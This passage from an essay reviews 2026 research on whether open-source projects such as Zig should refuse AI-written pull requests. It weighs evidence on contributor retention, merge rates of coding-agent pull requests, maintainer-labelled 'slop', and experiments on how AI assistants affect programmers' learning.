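Contributor poker makes sense only if the few contributors who stay are worth far more than the many who leave. Researchers described that pattern long before LLMs could write code. *Same Project, Different Start* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that half of contributors contribute only once. *Characterizing the Roles of Contributors in Open-source Scientific Software Projects* (2020) reports similar figures for scientific software. In a sample of 5,000 contributors, 29% made a single commit (one recorded change to the code) and 40% were active for no more than a day. On average, those active for longer stayed for 1.37 years and made 116 commits.

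A few developers typically do about 80% of a project's work, according to earlier research cited in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026). The share varies more in newer data from *An Empirical Analysis of Community and Coding Patterns* (2026), which compares projects for social good with conventional ones. Core contributors to the social-good projects often made more than 80% of the commits all year round, while their share in the conventional projects sometimes dropped below 60%.

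Commit counts probably exaggerate how much these people matter, because core contributors often have permission to change the code directly and can make ten small commits where an outsider has to bundle everything into one PR. The effect of their leaving is a better measure. *Same Project, Different Start* cites research in which the turnover of core developers could double the time it took to fix bugs. It also cites a finding less favorable to Cro, that 45% of core contributors go completely inactive for at least a year. A project that puts effort into developing contributors will therefore lose many of them, even after they join the core. Still, this premise holds up well.

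### Whether projects merge fewer AI-written pull requests

Most research on coding agents' PRs uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 PRs that five agents created on GitHub. It also includes 6,618 PRs by people for comparison, according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026). According to *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026), Li and colleagues, who compiled AIDev, reported that projects accepted the agents' PRs far less often than the human ones.

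A gap like that could simply mean less capable people use agents. Watanabe and colleagues addressed this by comparing PRs made with Claude Code to other PRs by the same people. Projects merged the Claude Code PRs less often, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). This is better evidence that the tool made a difference, though people may give an agent different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

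Even so, projects merged most of the agent PRs in these samples. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from 11,048 closed PRs in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and projects merged 6,774 of them (61%). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 68% acceptance rate for GitHub Copilot's agent among PRs that had received a review or comment. Cynthia and colleagues examined 9,427 PRs and found that projects merged 72%. These rates look hard to reconcile with Cro's "overwhelming majority" of bad PRs or Kelley's "invariably garbage".

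#### Insiders and strangers

The merge rates are compatible with Zig's experience, because they combine PRs from people a project knows with PRs from strangers. If a maintainer has an agent write a fix, then checks and merges it, that PR counts as a success. So does an employee's merged PR in their company's own repository. Suppose a project gets 80 agent PRs from its own developers and merges 68, then gets 20 from strangers and merges two. Its overall merge rate is 70%, but a reviewer who handles only the strangers' PRs rejects nine out of ten.

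Cynthia and colleagues went further and excluded anyone who had not opened a PR before 2025, which cut the sample from 28,769 PRs to 12,925. This made sense because they wanted to measure experience gained without agents, but it also removed everyone who had started contributing with an agent, the group Cro is worried about. Among the remaining developers, those with less experience in a project were more likely than core developers to merge agent PRs without running any automated checks.

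The best evidence on strangers comes from Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They collected 1.2 million PRs from 294 widely used repositories, projected 2025 from the 2023 and 2024 figures, and compared the projection with what happened. Contributors sent about 520 (6.8%) more PRs a week than expected. The merge rate for one-time contributors, meaning people who sent a repository exactly one PR or issue, fell from roughly 50% to 41%, a relative drop of 18%. For everyone else the drop was only 3.5%.

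Afroz and colleagues did not check which PRs involved AI. They treated AI-assisted contributions as routine from the start of 2025, so the effects of anything else that changed that year, such as a harder job market that made people more eager to pad their GitHub profiles, would be counted as effects of AI. They repeated the test with January 2024 as a false starting point and found no such change in PRs, which makes ordinary fluctuation a less likely explanation.

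In their data, one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra PRs a week, which complicates the idea that the increase comes from strangers who contribute once and leave. The rest came from people who had contributed to the repository more than once, although that group also includes anyone who sends five bad PRs in a weekend and disappears.

#### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

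Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) instead started from the PRs that maintainers complain about. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, they searched 10,000 popular repositories for PRs whose title or label called them slop, AI junk or something similar. They found 1,786 such PRs from 1,074 authors, and projects had merged eleven of them.

That merge rate is close to meaningless, since hardly anyone merges a PR after labeling it slop. The study is more useful for its description of the PRs. Two thirds mentioned an issue they were meant to address, so they looked orderly. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 2% did so after a maintainer asked. Maintainers rejected PRs for reasons including changes that made no sense (122 PRs), simply looking AI-generated (117), and missing tests or other proof (67).

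When projects closed a slop PR without merging it, they did so within about six hours half the time, and the typical slop PR drew a single comment. Most slop PRs therefore seem to be the kind that a reviewer can dismiss in minutes. Others take more of a reviewer's time because they pass for ordinary work until the author has to answer questions. Raskin and colleagues could count these only if a maintainer eventually labeled them.

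The sample is also lopsided. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any such PRs, and two of those repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of them. Other projects may close slop without labeling it, so the true number is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy for 141 of the PRs. A project that forbids AI-written PRs will reject them however good they are, so their low merge rate is not evidence about their quality. This weakens any defense of a ban that relies on merge rates.

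#### What review costs

A low merge rate doesn't by itself mean that reviewers spent much time. There is less research on review time than on merge rates, and it is harder to interpret. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead* reports that AI-assisted PRs from inexperienced developers need more review than those from experienced ones. Since both groups used AI, the difference reflects experience. This finding is consistent with Cro's worry about newcomers, but it can't show that the same newcomers would have needed less help without an LLM.

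Reviewers would need to rely less on LLM use as a warning sign if they could predict in another way whether a PR will be accepted and how much review it will need. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried this with AIDev, using only what a maintainer can see when a PR arrives. Their models predicted acceptance very well, and the clarity of the PR description was one of the most useful predictors. The models were poor at predicting how many comments a PR would need or how long it would take to merge. A project could use such a model to sort its queue, but the model would pick out promising patches rather than the promising contributors that contributor poker aims to find.

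### Learning with an LLM

Experiments have tested the learning claim better than the others. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All used Python regularly, and none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

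The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. AI users were not significantly faster on average, since some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant:

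| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
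| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. If these differences are real, the learning claim is true of only some LLM users, and Cro was wrong to say "inherently". The table also partly supports blue, who wanted Zig to welcome people who ask an assistant to explain an unfamiliar part of the compiler. But blue also wanted to allow help with tracking down bugs, and the people who relied on the assistant for that learned the least.

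The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with and might have scored well with any tool. This matters less to a reviewer than it would to a teacher. If curious people use LLMs differently from people in a hurry, a reviewer can learn something about a newcomer's prospects from how they use an LLM, even if using it that way has no effect on them.

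The researchers' early trials are also relevant to enforcement. On the first recruitment platform they tried, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. This shows how little a written rule can do when nobody is watching, though these were paid strangers with little at stake, and volunteers who care about Zig may well behave better.

#### Other experiments

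Several later experiments had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with AI and 26 without. The AI group scored much higher on the programming tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on both quizzes about what they remembered. In the later quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had also spent about 50% longer on the work, which may explain some of the difference. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studies coding agents, which are closer to current practice, and concludes that they make people more productive but leave them with a poorer understanding.

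An experiment by Sankaranarayanan tested whether novices could repair their code when a fault appeared later, an ability Cro explicitly wants from contributors. After the novices had built a program, he removed parts it needed to handle slow or failed requests for data. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports that 18 of the 26 people who had worked without AI repaired the program, compared with six of the 26 who had used AI without restrictions. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) explains that the generated code had worked immediately, so the AI users never had to learn how its parts fitted together. They looked for the fault in the wrong place, the buttons and menus.

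Classroom research is less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students and found no significant overall effect on exam results. Students did much better when they could use AI in the exam. When they couldn't, the effect was close to zero, at −0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24. Shen and Tamkin's gap was 0.74 on the same kind of scale, well outside that range.

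The two results may be compatible. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and tested them within the hour. A student in a course that lasts weeks has a teacher, homework and an upcoming exam, and so has more reason to find out what the AI's code does. The results of the ten studies also varied widely. A newcomer who wants a first PR merged is probably more like Shen and Tamkin's participants, while someone who plans to spend years working on a compiler may be more like the student.

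None of these experiments included a code reviewer. The learning claim is that LLM users don't learn *through review*, and a test of it would have to give AI users and non-users the same reviewer's comments, then compare what each group could do afterwards. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) proposes a practical version, in which newcomers who complete a task with AI then do a follow-up task without it. Until someone tries this, the claim is a reasonable inference from studies of people who learned alone.

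### Whether newcomers who use AI come back

None of the studies found here compares how often newcomers with and without AI return to a project or become trusted. They therefore provide no direct evidence for or against the prediction claim, on which Cro mostly relies.

The closest research is on Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers a stipend to work on an open-source project under a mentor. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors reported that applications and first contributions had become weak evidence of ability. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked right and later found that the person couldn't use basic command-line tools. Another wanted contributors to explain the reasons for a change and got AI-written answers. These accounts match what Cro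 says happened at Zig, and they come from people with no stake in Zig's policy.

The mentors could only say that they were worried about retention, though. One wondered whether contributors would "stick to the project and the community". Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, and the people who post most on a mailing list may be those with the worst experiences. Retaining mentors may be the more urgent problem, since one organisation had already left the programme, unable to keep up with the extra work.

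The interviews offer some evidence about which rules are workable. Mentors found it nearly impossible to tell whether AI had written something, so they had to look for clues when applying rules about authorship. Rules requiring contributors to understand their code were easier to apply, because a mentor could ask a contributor to explain the code and teach them in the same conversation. Even so, one mentor estimated that reviewing work with disclosed AI use took 20% to 30% longer.

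#### Indirect evidence

vLLM and SGLang are two programs for running language models, and their contributors are presumably quick to adopt AI tools. If AI use drove newcomers away after one PR, such projects would be a likely place to see it. In *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), a study of 33,228 PRs, about 40% of each month's authors were new in the most recent period, and the number of returning authors was growing faster than the number of new ones. But both projects were growing quickly, many of their contributors may be paid to take part, and the figures include only people whose PRs the projects merged. They aren't split by AI use either.

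The evidence is clearer on how soon a project can tell who will stay. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a paper on tools for building AI agents, reports that most contributors who leave do so in the first 30 days, and that people who haven't returned within 90 days rarely do. The highest retention it discusses, 69%, was in a project where more than half of the early contributors had links to Microsoft. Contributors came back largely because their own work depended on the software. If the same is true of Zig, asking newcomers whether they use the language for anything important might predict who will stay better than asking whether they used an LLM.

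Early behaviour also partly predicts who becomes a long-term contributor. *Same Project, Different Start* cites a model that, given one person who did and one who didn't, identified the right one more than three quarters of the time. Nobody appears to have checked whether adding LLM use to such a model improves its predictions, which would be the most direct test of Cro's "risk factor".

A proper comparison would need many newcomers. If LLM users had a 2% chance of becoming trusted and others had a 10% chance, as in the invented example earlier, researchers would need to follow about 140 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. If the LLM users' chance were 6%, they would need about 720 in each group. The latest version of Zig had only 206 contributors, many of them not new, and nobody there can openly use an LLM. A study would have to draw on many projects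 that allow AI and ask for disclosure, such as LLVM, and then wait a year or more. It would also have to compare people with similar experience, because beginners are less likely to stay and that alone might explain any difference.

### An economic model of open source

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper, models a different way in which AI might reduce the number of contributors. In the model, AI makes software easier to produce but reduces contact between users and projects. People who let an agent choose and install a library may never read its documentation or report a bug. The model assumes that this contact sustains voluntary work on open source by giving maintainers something in return for their code. So as more people build software through agents, maintainers have less reason to share their code, even though its use is growing.

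How far this applies to Zig depends on whether that assumption holds there. The Zig Software Foundation relies on donations, and its largest individual donor uses AI heavily, so its funding doesn't depend on users' attention in quite the way the model requires. But Zig recruits its core team from users who started contributing. If more programmers let an agent choose the language, fewer of them may become contributors.

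The ban can't change this because it covers what people send to Zig, not how they use Zig. The paper proposes funding maintainers through platform revenue sharing, direct payments and other sources of income, and explicitly rejects slowing the adoption of AI. Its model supports the view that engaged people are worth protecting, but it doesn't show that refusing AI-written PRs protects them.

### What changes as coding agents improve

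Most of this evidence is about weaker tools than people have now. Shen and Tamkin's participants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Cynthia and colleagues' PRs date from before August 2025. By late 2026, agents can do work that would take skilled programmers months, at least when there are good tests to check it against. Claude's translation of Bun passed the entire test suite within eleven days, and Ladybird's agents made most of a month's progress on tens of thousands of browser tests in five days. Agents have also become common. Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), estimated that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted them by February.

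The complaint about broken code is therefore getting weaker. An agent that compiles its work and responds to the errors should rarely submit code that calls a function that doesn't exist. The patches that projects accept also seem to last. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed almost 650,000 lines from 2,794 merged PRs and found that developers did not modify agents' code any sooner than human code. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they concluded that the answer depends on how one measures survival. Both papers cover only code that a reviewer had already accepted.

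If good LLM-based patches become common, searching for them will also waste less time. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the search was worthwhile only if at least half of the LLM-based PRs were very good. That would have been an unrealistic assumption about strangers' work in 2025. It is less unrealistic now, but people still send bad PRs despite having better agents. Raskin and colleagues found 62 slop PRs from January 2026 and 335 from July. Some of that increase may come from maintainers using the label more, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is going away.

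Other parts of the case for the ban hold even when AI-generated code is good. Review time gets scarcer when a contributor can produce five good patches in the time one used to take, because reviewers still have to judge whether each one fits Zig's unsettled design. Reviewers also learn less about a contributor from a patch that AI has improved, as Kling found at Ladybird.

The learning claim may become stronger with agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people using the assistant at least had to think about what to ask. An agent that gets everything right the first time leaves its user with no errors to learn from. But the same agent can explain Zig's compiler far better than GPT-4o could, which would help newcomers who want an explanation.

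It is unclear whether the prediction claim will hold. Reviewers will learn less from a contributor's LLM use once most good programmers use agents by default, but those who avoid agents for Zig's sake would then stand out for their patience or their respect for the project. That might still be useful to reviewers, though it is a different signal from the one Cro described.

Better agents might also change how valuable a trusted contributor is. An agent can now write many of the patches that a project once needed a regular contributor for, but someone still has to judge them. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot, peripheral contributors produced more and core contributors did less development of their own, which it attributes to a heavier maintenance burden. If that pattern continues, Zig will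 need fewer people to write patches and more people whose judgement the core team trusts.
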